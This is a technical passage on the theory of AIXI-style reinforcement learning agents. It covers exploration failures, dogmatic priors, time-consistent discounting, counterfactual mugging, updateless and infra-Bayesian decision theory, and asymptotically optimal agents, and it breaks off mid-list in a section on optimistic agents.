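If μ is deterministic, the reason, as for Solomonoff's predictor, is that the surviving weight cannot drop below μ's weight. If μ involves chance, its share of the weight can fall as well as rise, so the proof has to rule out that it shrinks to zero. Hutter's proof uses the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h), which is μ's starting weight divided by its current weight. After any history, the average of the next ratio under μ is no higher than the current ratio. A positive quantity with this property converges to a finite value with probability 1, so μ's share stays above some positive level.

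This convergence is called on-policy because it concerns only the actions the agent takes. Leike points out that another policy may be much better in μ. If the agent underestimates that policy, it may never follow it and so never discover the mistake.

### A ratio that never changes

Suppose the agent has two buttons and only two environments matter. In both, the left button gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The right button always gives 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B. A starts with 99.5% of the weight and B with 0.5%.

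By Bayes' rule, the ratio after t steps is

199 × [A(e_1 | a_1) / B(e_1 | a_1)] × … × [A(e_t | a_t) / B(e_t | a_t)].

If the agent presses left, both environments give probability 1/2 to whatever reward arrives, so the factor for that step is 1. After a million left presses, the ratio is still 199. A single right press would decide between the two environments, because a reward of 0 refutes B and a reward of 1 refutes A.

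With γ = 0.99, AIXI never presses right. Pressing left forever is worth 0.5. Pressing right once and then doing whatever turns out best is worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 in A and 1 in B. The average is 0.995 × 0.495 + 0.005 × 1, or about 0.4975, so AIXI presses left. This leaves the shares unchanged, so AIXI repeats the same calculation and the same choice at every step. If B is the true environment, AIXI earns 0.5 per step forever, exactly as it predicts, when it could have earned 1.

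A more patient agent would find out, because with γ = 0.999 the trial press has a value of about 0.502, and AIXI makes it at the first step.

Hutter identified a condition under which this cannot happen. He calls an environment uniform if the prediction error for every action the agent could have taken is at most a constant multiple of the error for the action it took. For uniform environments and a bounded horizon, the proportion of wrong decisions, weighted by how much reward they lose, tends to zero. The two-button example is not uniform, since the error is zero for the left button but not for the right. Hutter conceded that some relevant environments are not uniform either.

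### Heaven and hell

A bolder agent would have done better in the two-button example, but Hutter's heaven-and-hell example shows that in some cases no agent can be sure of doing well. There are two possible environments and two actions, 0 and 1, and only the agent's first action affects its rewards. In the first environment, an agent that starts with action 0 receives a reward of 1 at every step, and an agent that starts with action 1 never receives any reward. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped.

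An agent that knows which environment it is in earns the maximum reward. Any other agent must guess, and either choice earns nothing in one of the two environments. Tossing a coin gives an expected reward of only half the maximum in both.

The first reward correctly eliminates one of the two environments. From then on the agent knows which one it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

Another of Hutter's examples has no traps, but learning is very slow. As with a password, one action out of N gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An agent can only try the actions one at a time, so in the worst case it fails N − 1 times. That is about a million failures for a 20-bit password, whereas a predictor makes at most 20 errors on a sequence with a 20-bit program. An error bound for agents that depends only on the length of the true program must therefore grow exponentially with that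 length.

Hutter suggested that it would be fairer to count an error at each step where AIXI acts differently from how an agent that knew μ would act after the same history. The wrong choice between heaven and hell then counts as one error instead of a lifetime of lost reward. He claimed that the proportion of steps that are errors tends to zero in every environment "of relevance", though he allowed that there might be strange exceptions.

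### The two theorems of 2002

No agent can do well in every environment, so one can ask instead whether some other agent does better than AIXI. Hutter answered this in two ways in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). Both answers apply to any finite or countable class of environments, with any positive weights w_q that sum to 1. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest average value under those weights, and AIXI is the special case in which the class contains all environments that a program can approximate from below.

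A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The Bayes-optimal policy always has this property. If some policy p did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, its weighted average

V_ξ(p) = Σ w_q V_q(p)

would be higher too, because every weight is positive. But the Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest average, so no such p exists.

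The same argument limits trade-offs. If p does better than AIXI in some environments and worse in others, its weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses. For example, if p does worse only in an environment with a 10-bit program, by 0.0005, it can do better in an environment with a 20-bit program by at most 1,024 × 0.0005, or about 0.5. Conversely, a loss of 0.5 in the 20-bit environment allows a gain of at most 0.0005 in the 10-bit one. Hutter calls this property balanced Pareto optimality. These limits show how AIXI favours environments with short programs.

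The second theorem is about learning. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average as the number of steps grows, whichever environment in the class is the true one. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. The proof compares shortfalls, meaning how far a policy falls below the best possible value V*_q in each environment:

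1. Suppose that some policy p has a shortfall of at most Δ in every environment.
2. The average shortfall of p, weighted by w_q, is then also at most Δ.
3. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average value, so it has the lowest weighted average shortfall, which is therefore at most Δ.
4. The true environment μ contributes w_μ times its own shortfall to this average, and no contribution is negative. The Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in μ is therefore at most Δ/w_μ.

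As the number of steps grows, Δ tends to zero while w_μ stays fixed. (If Δ does not shrink at the same rate in all environments, a slightly longer argument gives the same conclusion.)

Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the last percept and the current action. The process is ergodic if some policy keeps returning to every possible percept, which means the agent can recover from any mistake. One simple policy that is self-optimising for this class acts at random for the first 10,000 of a million steps, estimates how the environment responds, and then takes the best actions according to those estimates. The random phase reduces the average reward by at most 1%, and the estimates are off by something like 1%, up to constants that depend on the environment. The Bayes-optimal policy has no separate random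 phase, but by the theorem it must also learn.

With discounting, the result holds only if the horizon grows without limit, as it does when the reward at step k has weight 1/k². The two-button example, which is ergodic, illustrates this. An agent with γ fixed at 0.99 never tries the right button, while an agent whose horizon keeps growing eventually expects to gain more from trying it than it would lose.

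AIXI's own class of environments does not meet the theorem's condition. The class contains both heaven-and-hell environments, and no policy does well in both, so no policy is self-optimising for the whole class and the theorem guarantees nothing for it. Meulemans and colleagues list self-optimisation among AIXI's properties, but AIXI has it only conditionally.

### AIXI stops exploring

The claim about the proportion of errors was still open. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to every fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, describe Hutter's earlier conjecture that AIXI's average shortfall, measured from wherever its own actions have led it, tends to zero in every computable environment. They explain that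 Orseau proved no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior achieves this. The key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A variant of the two-button example shows how this can happen even to an agent that explores at first. The left button now always gives a reward of 0.5. In environment 0, the right button always gives 0. In environment n, for each n ≥ 1, the right button gives 0 before step n and 1 from step n on. Environment 0 has weight 1/2 and environment n has weight 2^−(n+1).

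If the agent presses right at step s and gets no reward, it rules out environments 1 to s. The later ones survive with a total weight of 2^−(s+1), so the environments in which pressing right will ever be rewarded hold 1/(2^s + 1) of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.99, another trial can be worthwhile only if that share is above about 1%. After a failed trial at step 6, the share is 1/65, or 1.5%, and the agent may try again. After one at step 7, it is 1/129, or 0.8%, and the agent never presses right again. All the environments in which right starts to be rewarded after the last trial remain consistent with the history forever. If one of them is true, the agent will keep getting 0.5 instead of 1.

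Lattimore and Hutter find Orseau's result somewhat surprising because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration against reward in a principled way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes AIXI as making this trade-off automatically and no longer exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. That is accurate, but the certainty need not come from evidence. In the example, the agent's confidence that going right will never yield reward comes mostly from its initial weights.

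*Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau's later paper on the subject, concludes that AIXI's suboptimal behaviour is "still the most rational one". An agent that kept testing everything would eventually test something fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) illustrates this danger with a memory from one of its authors, who wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would enable him to fly but never tested the idea.

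### The dogmatic prior

Not flying is a good decision because the evidence against human flight is strong. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can be just as firm about a belief for which it has no evidence at all. They constructed what they call a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow almost any policy one likes. The construction works as follows:

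1. Choose any computable policy p, such as "always press left", and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
2. Define a punishing environment. As long as the agent follows p, it produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ. After the first action that departs from p, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Form a new mixture ξ′ that gives the punishing environment weight 1/2 and multiplies all the weights in ξ by ε/2. Every environment still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is a universal mixture too.
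4. Let AIXI use ξ′. While it follows p, the punishing environment and ξ give every percept the same probability, so the ratio between their weights stays at 1 to ε.
5. AIXI compares p with the alternatives. Leaving p earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has a share of 100/101, so leaving p is worth at most 1/101.

The table shows the comparison if ξ predicts an average reward of 0.5 for always pressing left.

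| Hypothesis | Share | Always press left | Press right at some point now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing environment | 100/101 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture ξ | 1/101 | 0.5 | at most 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.5 | at most 0.0099 |

AIXI therefore keeps pressing left as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. Pressing the right button once would refute the punishing environment if any reward followed. But AIXI never presses it, so the punishing environment stays consistent with the history.

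Showing a dogmatic AIXI a great deal of information about the world before it acts doesn't help, even though background knowledge reduces the influence of the prior in prediction. The theorem holds for every history that p could have produced and in which p's expected future reward is greater than ε. As long as the agent follows p, the punishing environment assigns the same probability as ξ to whatever the agent sees, so these observations are not evidence against that environment.

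Switching to the machine that gives this prior with ε = 0.01 makes programs for the original machine only about 7 bits longer. Solomonoff's predictor then makes at most 7 more errors over an infinite sequence, but AIXI can keep pressing the wrong button for as long as that button gives a non-negligible reward.

Leike and Hutter describe how this affects AIXI's performance on some simple tasks. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and p gets one bit in three right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about p also gets one in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. When choosing between slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average. If the agent counts rewards over only a finite number of steps, then for every policy, computable or not, some prior makes AIXI follow that policy for its whole lifetime.

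They give another bad prior, under which AIXI has no preferences. Suppose the agent has two actions and a horizon of m steps. On their machine, every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step, and the machine swaps the two actions at each step where the bit is 1. All combinations of swaps are equally likely at the start, so the two actions remain equally good throughout the m steps. Every policy is then optimal, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, because all its programs are longer than m bits.

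This failure also does not occur in the class of ergodic Markov decision processes if the horizon grows without limit. The class contains no punishing environments, because an environment the agent can never leave is not ergodic.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

The theorem on Pareto optimality holds for all positive weights, so it still applies under the dogmatic prior, and an AIXI that presses left forever is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments, so the property does not distinguish between policies.

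No policy p has a rival that does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If such a rival existed, the two policies would have to differ, so there would be a history h that both could produce and after which p takes some action L and the rival takes a different action R. In one possible environment, the percepts in h appear whatever the agent does, and the reward after that is 1 forever if the next action is L and 0 forever otherwise. Both policies earn the same up to the end of h, but afterwards p earns the maximum and the rival earns nothing. The rival therefore does worse than p in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that it does at least as well in all of them.

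The environment always belongs to the class, even if no program can compute p, because its program only has to contain the finite list of percepts in h and the one action L. Leike and Hutter call it a buddy environment. For any policy and any rival, there is a buddy environment in which the policy does better than the rival. These environments have finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is trivial even in classes much smaller than AIXI's.

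Pareto optimality is a necessary condition for an optimal agent, as Hutter said. But the policy "always press left" is also Pareto optimal, so meeting the condition isn't a reason to prefer AIXI. Balanced Pareto optimality does distinguish between policies, because it is equivalent to having the highest weighted average value. But it depends on the weights, which depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

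### Optimal by construction

Hutter had anticipated in 2003 that the search for an independent proof of optimality might fail, and he suggested that AIXI could instead be regarded as optimal by construction. Statisticians do this in simpler problems. For example, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out, treats all possible chances as equally likely, and maximises expected winnings. John Gittins found the exact solution, and many people call it optimal without asking for further proof. AIXI does the same with a larger class of possibilities and with weights that favour short programs. On this view, a theorem that compares AIXI with an agent that knows μ only measures how much harder it is to act without that knowledge.

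The defence is partly sound, because the heaven-and-hell example shows that no agent could meet a standard that ignores weights altogether. An agent that refuses a gamble because it expects a bad result is behaving consistently, even if the result would have been good.

The defence also applies to an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which is optimal by construction in the same sense. The defence therefore depends on whether the weights are reasonable. For the slot machines, anyone can inspect the assumption that all chances are equally likely and decide whether to accept it. Even that assumption is contested, because it gives the law "all ravens are black" a probability of zero. For AIXI, the corresponding assumption is the choice of a universal machine, and nobody has found a natural one. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller looked for weights over machines that would stay stable as the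 machines simulate one another, and proved that no such weights exist.

One could accept only machines that can exchange programs with some ordinary reference machine using short interpreters. This rule excludes the machine that swaps actions if the agent's life is long. It does not exclude the dogmatic machine, which needs only short interpreters in both directions if p is simple and ε is not too small. The rule also does not specify which reference machine to use.

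A participant in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suggested that there may be no correct prior but still "the right prior for me", which a designer could try to work out and build into an agent. This fits the defence well, but it makes AIXI's optimality relative to the designer's judgement. Leike and Hutter likewise conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Adding exploration can remove some of this dependence, but the resulting agent is no longer AIXI.

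### Measuring intelligence with the same prior

The Legg–Hutter score of a policy p is V_ξ(p) before any history, and AIXI maximises this value by definition. *From AGI to ASI* calls AIXI the upper bound of the measure, but this is true only if the measure and the agent use the same weights.

If they don't, AIXI can do very badly. Leike and Hutter take any AIXI, note its first action, and give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. When policies are scored with the new weights, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. They also show that any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the universal prior is chosen to suit it.

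Even with the weights fixed, a policy can score highly without being able to learn. If γ is 0.99, a policy that looks up AIXI's actions in a table for every possible history of the first 1,000 steps, and does nothing sensible afterwards, scores within 0.00005 of AIXI. The table would be enormous, but it is finite, so a computable policy can use it.

If each of two machines can run the other's programs with an interpreter of c bits, any environment's weights on the two machines differ by a factor of at most 2^c, and so do any policy's scores. For c = 10, a score of 0.9 on one machine guarantees only a score of at least about 0.0009 on the other.

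## 2009 to 2020: choosing a whole policy in advance instead of replanning

The Legg–Hutter score evaluates a policy before the first percept, when no environment program has been ruled out. AIXI chooses each action using only the programs consistent with its observations so far. An agent could instead choose a complete policy at the start, using the prior alone, and never replan. In AIXI's setting, this leads to the same actions as replanning if the agent's last step is fixed. The actions can differ if the horizon moves, or if the environment responds to what the policy would have done in situations that never arose.

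### Why planning once and replanning agree

Suppose the first percept is red or green, the agent then takes one action, L or R, and only three programs matter:

| Program | Weight | First percept | Action that earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | red | L |
| B | 1/4 | red | R |
| C | 1/4 | green | R |

An agent that plans once chooses "L after red, R after green", which has an expected reward of 3/4. A red percept refutes program C. A replanning agent then gives program A a weight of 2/3 and program B a weight of 1/3, so it also takes L.

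Program C did count when the first agent made its plan, but only towards the choice of what to do after green. In general, if p is the policy and the sum runs over all histories h of some fixed length, then

V(p) = Σ P(h | p) × (reward so far in h + V(p | h)),

where P(h | p) is the probability that p leads to h. What p would do after h affects only the term for h. If replanning after h found a better continuation, one could write it into the original policy, which would raise that term and leave the others alone. The original policy would then not have been the best. Hutter accordingly states that the two procedures coincide when the lifetime m is constant. They can differ only in how they break ties, or after histories that the chosen policy has no chance of producing.

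### When the horizon moves

The argument assumes that the agent values future rewards in the same way at every step. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows what can happen otherwise. In its example, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward on offer grows at each step, from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. The agent knows this, but it counts only rewards at the current step and the next.

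| Step | Collect now | Collect at the next step | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | wait |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | wait |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | wait |

At step 1 the agent plans to collect a reward of 2/3 at step 2, and it would earn that reward if it followed the plan. Instead, it changes its plan at step 2 and keeps changing it forever, earning nothing. The agent has learned nothing new, so the change of plan comes entirely from the horizon.

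An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps waits until step 10 and collects 10/11. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.9, the best time to collect is step 3. Viewed from step 1, collecting at step 3 is worth 0.81 × 3/4, or about 0.61, compared with 0.60 at step 2 and 0.58 at step 4. At step 2 the agent still prefers to wait until step 3, and at step 3 it collects.

Lattimore and Hutter give an exact condition for such consistency. Let d_t^k be the weight that an agent at step k gives to the reward at step t. The agent never has a reason to change its plan, in any environment, if and only if for each k there is a positive number α_k such that

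d_t^k = α_k × d_t^1 for all t ≥ k.

The weights on the remaining rewards may all grow or shrink by a common factor, since this doesn't change which policy is best, but their ratios must stay the same. If the ratio between the weights at two times changed, one could offer the agent a smaller reward at the earlier time and a larger one at the later time, sized so that it would switch from one to the other. Sunehag and Hutter used a similar argument to show that the weights of surviving hypotheses must keep their ratios.

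The two-step horizon violates the condition. At step 1, the reward at step 2 has weight 1 and the reward at step 3 has weight 0. At step 2, both rewards have weight 1.

If the weight depends only on the delay t − k, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice. Robert Strotz showed this for continuous time in 1955. People's preferences are often inconsistent. For example, many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, simulated an agent that knew its environment and used several kinds of discounting. They reproduced a number of the theoretical results.

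Weights can also depend on the agent's age. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) notes that the weights t^−β, with β above 1, are consistent and still let the agent look further ahead as it gets older. Hutter had considered both such weights and a sharp cutoff at a fixed multiple of the agent's age, and thought the two would lead to qualitatively similar behaviour. But the cutoff is not consistent, because as the agent ages it gives weight to rewards that had none before.

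Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by adding up the differences between the weights the agent uses at successive steps, so small violations of consistency, such as rounding errors, do little harm.

An agent that knows its preferences will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. In the example of the growing reward, one stable arrangement is to collect at any even step. At step 1 the agent waits, because it knows it will collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it collects, because it knows it would wait at step 3, and step 4 is beyond its horizon. Collecting at odd steps is equally stable but earns only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable arrangement always exists, but it may not be unique, which they see as a further reason to use consistent weights.

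Removing the horizon isn't a safe alternative. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is 10 days of work and 100 of holiday. The longer the lifetime, the later the holiday should start, so in the limit of an infinite lifetime the agent works forever and earns nothing.

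### Counterfactual mugging

Even with a fixed horizon, replanning can do worse than choosing a whole policy in advance if the reward in one branch depends on what the policy would do in another. Vladimir Nesov described such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails.

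| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Committing to pay before the toss is worth $4,950 in expectation. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing, so an agent that discards the heads branch will refuse. The earlier proof doesn't apply, because changing the instruction for tails also changes the reward after heads.

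If you knew about the game beforehand, you could sign a contract that costs you $1,000 for refusing to pay. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

AIXI cannot represent this problem. In Hutter's definition, a percept depends on the history and the current action. After heads, an agent that would have paid and an agent that would have refused have the same history, because Omega asked neither of them for anything. An environment program must therefore give both the same reward, or the same probability of each reward.

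One could write a program that contains a copy of some policy p, works out whether p would pay, and sets the reward after heads accordingly. But when AIXI compares policies, it runs each of them with this same program, and the program goes on consulting p. If p is a payer, the program gives $10,000 after heads to every policy, including those that refuse. Paying then looks like a pure loss, even before the toss. (Later designs, in which an agent also predicts its own actions, change what a hypothesis can contain.)

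The version with a contract is an ordinary environment, because signing is an action and so part of the history. AIXI would sign if it knew the rules and planned enough steps ahead. After tails it would pay $100 to avoid losing $1,000, so planning once and replanning would again lead to the same actions.

### Wei Dai's updateless proposal

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed an agent that would pay. Its decision algorithm S takes an input X, containing all the agent's memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The agent cares about a weighted list of world programs, some of which call S as a subroutine. For each possible Y, it works out how all these programs would run if S returned Y on input X, then picks the output with the highest expected utility. This approach became known as updateless decision theory.

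The agent never sets a program's weight to zero. If a program neither calls S with input X nor depends on the answer in some other way, it contributes the same amount whatever Y is, so the agent can ignore it. In ordinary cases this gives the same results as Bayesian updating. In one of Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colour of balls drawn without replacement from an urn with five red and five white balls. After a red ball, the best probability for another red is 4/9. The runs in which the first ball was white keep their weight, but in those runs the agent never has to predict the second ball after drawing a red one.

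In counterfactual mugging, a program depends on S's answer without calling S. The tails run calls S directly, but the heads run calls a routine that predicts what S would answer on tails. If the agent starts with $100 and S pays, the two runs end with $0 and $10,100, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, both end with $100. Paying gives the higher average, so the agent pays even after seeing that the coin landed tails.

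Dai left a large part of the problem open. The agent has to recognise that the prediction routine depends on the agent's own answer, even if the routine does not contain a copy of S. Dai assigned this task to a "mathematical intuition" module without saying how it would work.

There was also a flaw in choosing one output at a time. Suppose a program calls S with inputs 1 and 2 and pays only if the two outputs differ. While choosing its output for input 1, the agent must guess what it would do on input 2, and it may guess wrong. *UDT1.01* quotes Dai's discovery, in 2010, of an apparent counterexample to the assumption that the best local choices add up to the best overall strategy. The revised theory compares complete strategies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it formally: for every mapping f from inputs to outputs, compute

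EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of outcome E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. Then find the best mapping f* and, on input X, return f*(X).

This is the purest form of planning once. AIXI chooses the best action separately in each branch, but an agent can't do that if the branches affect one another. It may have to compare whole policies, which takes far more computation.

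### The infra-Bayesian update

A branch that did not occur can also matter without any predictor, if the agent judges policies by their worst case. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) developed a theory of such agents in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), mainly to handle cases where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across that set.

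Suppose a bag contains one red ball and two others, which are either both black or both yellow. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent is told only that the ball is not yellow, bets on red or black, and wins 1 if the bet is right.

| Bet | Others black | Others yellow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, judged in advance | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Black, judged in advance | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
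| Red, after Bayes' rule | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Black, after Bayes' rule | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to bet on black. But if the agent hears "not yellow" and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, it switches to red.

*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) describes this rule, known as full Bayesian updating, and an alternative, maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions that made the observation most probable. Here, maximum likelihood updating keeps only the bag with black balls, so the agent bets on black as planned. But if a yellow ball wins nothing, the best plan is to bet on red, which guarantees 1/3, while black could win nothing. Maximum likelihood updating still leads the agent to bet on black. The agent is told the same thing in both games, so a rule that ignores the prize for yellow can't follow the best plan in both.

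The infra-Bayesian update keeps track of that prize. Each hypothesis is a pair (m, b), where m assigns probabilities to histories and b is a constant amount of utility. After the agent observes h, the update described in *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)* is

(m, b) → (m restricted to h, b + expected utility under m outside h),

followed by a rescaling that applies to the whole set. Where a yellow ball wins 1, the hypothesis with yellow balls gets a constant of 2/3, and the one with black balls gets 0. Betting on black is now worth 2/3 + 0 under one hypothesis and 0 + 2/3 under the other, so its worst case is again 2/3. Betting on red has a worst case of 1/3, and the agent keeps to its plan.

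This works in general because the value of a policy under m is what it earns within h plus what it earns outside h. The update stores the second part in b, so the agent minimises over the same totals as it did in advance. If there is only one distribution, b is the same for every action the agent can still take, so dropping it makes no difference and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

A refuted hypothesis therefore remains in the worst-case calculation as a constant, which can leave the agent with no reason to choose the better of two actions. If a hypothesis gave the observation probability zero and predicted a total reward of only 0.1, no action can now have a worst case above 0.1. Two actions that would earn 0.5 and 0.9 under every remaining hypothesis then tie at 0.1.

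Kosoy and Appel's framework also covers counterfactual mugging. It uses one hypothesis in which Omega predicts that the agent will pay, and another in which Omega predicts that it will refuse. Under either hypothesis, if the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the agent receives an imaginary infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. A hypothesis with infinite utility can't be the worst case, so only the hypothesis in which Omega predicts correctly counts.

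After tails, the hypothesis that predicts payment has a constant of 5,000, which is half of $10,000. Paying adds half of −$100, for a total of 4,950. If the agent refuses, the worst case is the other hypothesis, with a total of 0, so the agent pays. The device works only if the agent has some chance of contradicting a wrong prediction. If a predictor never asks for payment from agents it expects to refuse, the hypothesis that predicts refusal never leads to Nirvana, and it can remain the worst case even for an agent that would pay.

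### Objections and replies

The obvious objection to paying Omega is that the coin has already landed. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, people generally agree that you should commit to paying in advance if you can, but disagree about whether to pay if you didn't. One commenter on Nesov's post replied that to be the sort of person who pays when asked, you have to pay when asked. This explains why being such a person is valuable before the toss, but it gives someone who cares only about what can still happen no reason to pay afterwards.

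LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a more practical argument for paying. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory, the two most common, would endorse paying if asked before the toss but refuse after the coin lands tails. An AI system that followed either theory would therefore have an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky, so it might be better to build it to pay from the start. But an agent that rewrites itself gains only from commitments about coins whose outcome it does not yet know, so the argument supports paying for future tosses but not for the one in Nesov's story.

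In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a review of a closely related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the standard of success. Suppose a predictor puts a million dollars in one transparent box only if it expects you to leave behind another containing $1,000. Almost everyone who takes one box gets rich. Schwarz holds that taking both is still rational, because you get $1,000 more whatever you see in the boxes, and that the predictor is rewarding irrational people. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* avoids the dispute by treating such choices as cooperation with one's past self, which gives the same recommendations without a new account of rational choice. Counterfactual mugging remains the harder case because the benefit goes to other possible selves, as LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* notes.

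Another of Nesov's commenters imagined No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet one of the two, and it is No-mega with probability p, being a payer is better only if 4,950 × (1 − p) is more than 10,000 × p, so p must be below about 33%. Others replied that No-mega hardly matters once Omega has appeared. But an updateless agent doesn't give No-mega less weight when Omega appears, so whether it pays depends on how likely each was at the start.

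*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the probability of one half comes from once you know that the coin landed tails. For a fair coin, most people would accept one half as the starting probability. For a universal prior, the starting weights depend on the choice of machine, and an updateless agent keeps using them whatever it observes. Suppose that under a hypothesis with a weight of 1%, agents receive $10,000 if they would pay $100 in the other 99% of cases. Once observations have refuted that hypothesis, an updating agent keeps its $100, but an updateless agent pays, because under the starting weights the expected gain is $100 (1% of $10,000) and the expected loss is $99 (99% of $100).

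## 2011 to 2026: agents that explore among the surviving hypotheses

AIXI discards an environment when a percept refutes it, but it may stop gathering evidence while many environments still fit the history. From 2011 on, researchers designed agents that keep testing the environments that remain. These agents eventually act well in every environment of a given class, including some where AIXI would get stuck.

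### Three standards for acting well in the end

An agent's shortfall is again how far its policy p falls below the best achievable value, here after the history h that its own actions have produced: V*_μ(h) − V_μ(p | h). Asymptotic optimality means that the shortfall tends to zero, whichever environment in the class is true. It has three versions:

- Strong: the shortfall tends to zero with probability 1.
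- Weak: the average shortfall over the first n steps tends to zero with probability 1.
- In mean: the expected shortfall at step t tends to zero as t grows.

The table compares four agents whose shortfall is large at the steps described and zero at all others.

| Steps with a large shortfall | Strong | Weak | In mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only steps before 1,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | yes | no |
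| Each step t, independently, with probability 1/t | no | yes | yes |
| All steps from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1, with probability 1/k for each k | no | no | yes |

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discounting is computable. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent cannot keep making long runs of "down" there, because each run gives up too much reward. With γ = 0.99, there is a step T after which it never takes "down" 29 times in a row. A second environment is the same, except that taking "down" 29 times in a row after step T unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never discovers this, so both environments fit its history forever. In the second environment it earns at most 0.5 per step, while unlocking the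 reward is worth about 0.75.

A weakly optimal agent can keep checking, but less and less often. No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because an environment can simulate the policy and reward only the actions the policy doesn't take. If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. A reward might then require a sequence of actions as long as the agent's life so far, and repeated checks for it would take up a fixed share of the agent's time.

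With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter did find a weakly optimal agent. It goes through a list of all the environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history, much as Gold's learner names the first program that agrees with the data. At each step k, it also has a 1/k probability of starting a burst of random actions about log k steps long. These bursts take up about a hundred of the first million steps.

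The agent moves down its list when a percept refutes its current environment, and it never moves past the true environment μ, so it eventually stays with some environment ν. Suppose acting optimally for ν were often much worse than acting optimally for μ. At those steps, following μ's best policy for some fixed number of steps h would produce a percept that ν rules out. Infinitely many exploration bursts start at such steps, and with two available actions, each burst has a chance of about 2^−h of matching μ's best policy for long enough. One eventually does and refutes ν, which contradicts the assumption that the agent stays with ν.

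No program can run this agent on the full class of computable environments, because no algorithm can list exactly those environments. A computer with a source of random numbers can run it on a smaller class that an algorithm can list.

### Following the most favourable survivor

Random bursts waste effort on actions that no surviving hypothesis recommends. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, replaced them with optimism. Their agent works as follows:

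1. Start with a finite set of deterministic environments that includes the true one.
2. Among all pairs of a policy and a surviving environment, find the pair (p, q) with the highest value.
3. Follow p. After each percept, remove every environment that predicted a different one.
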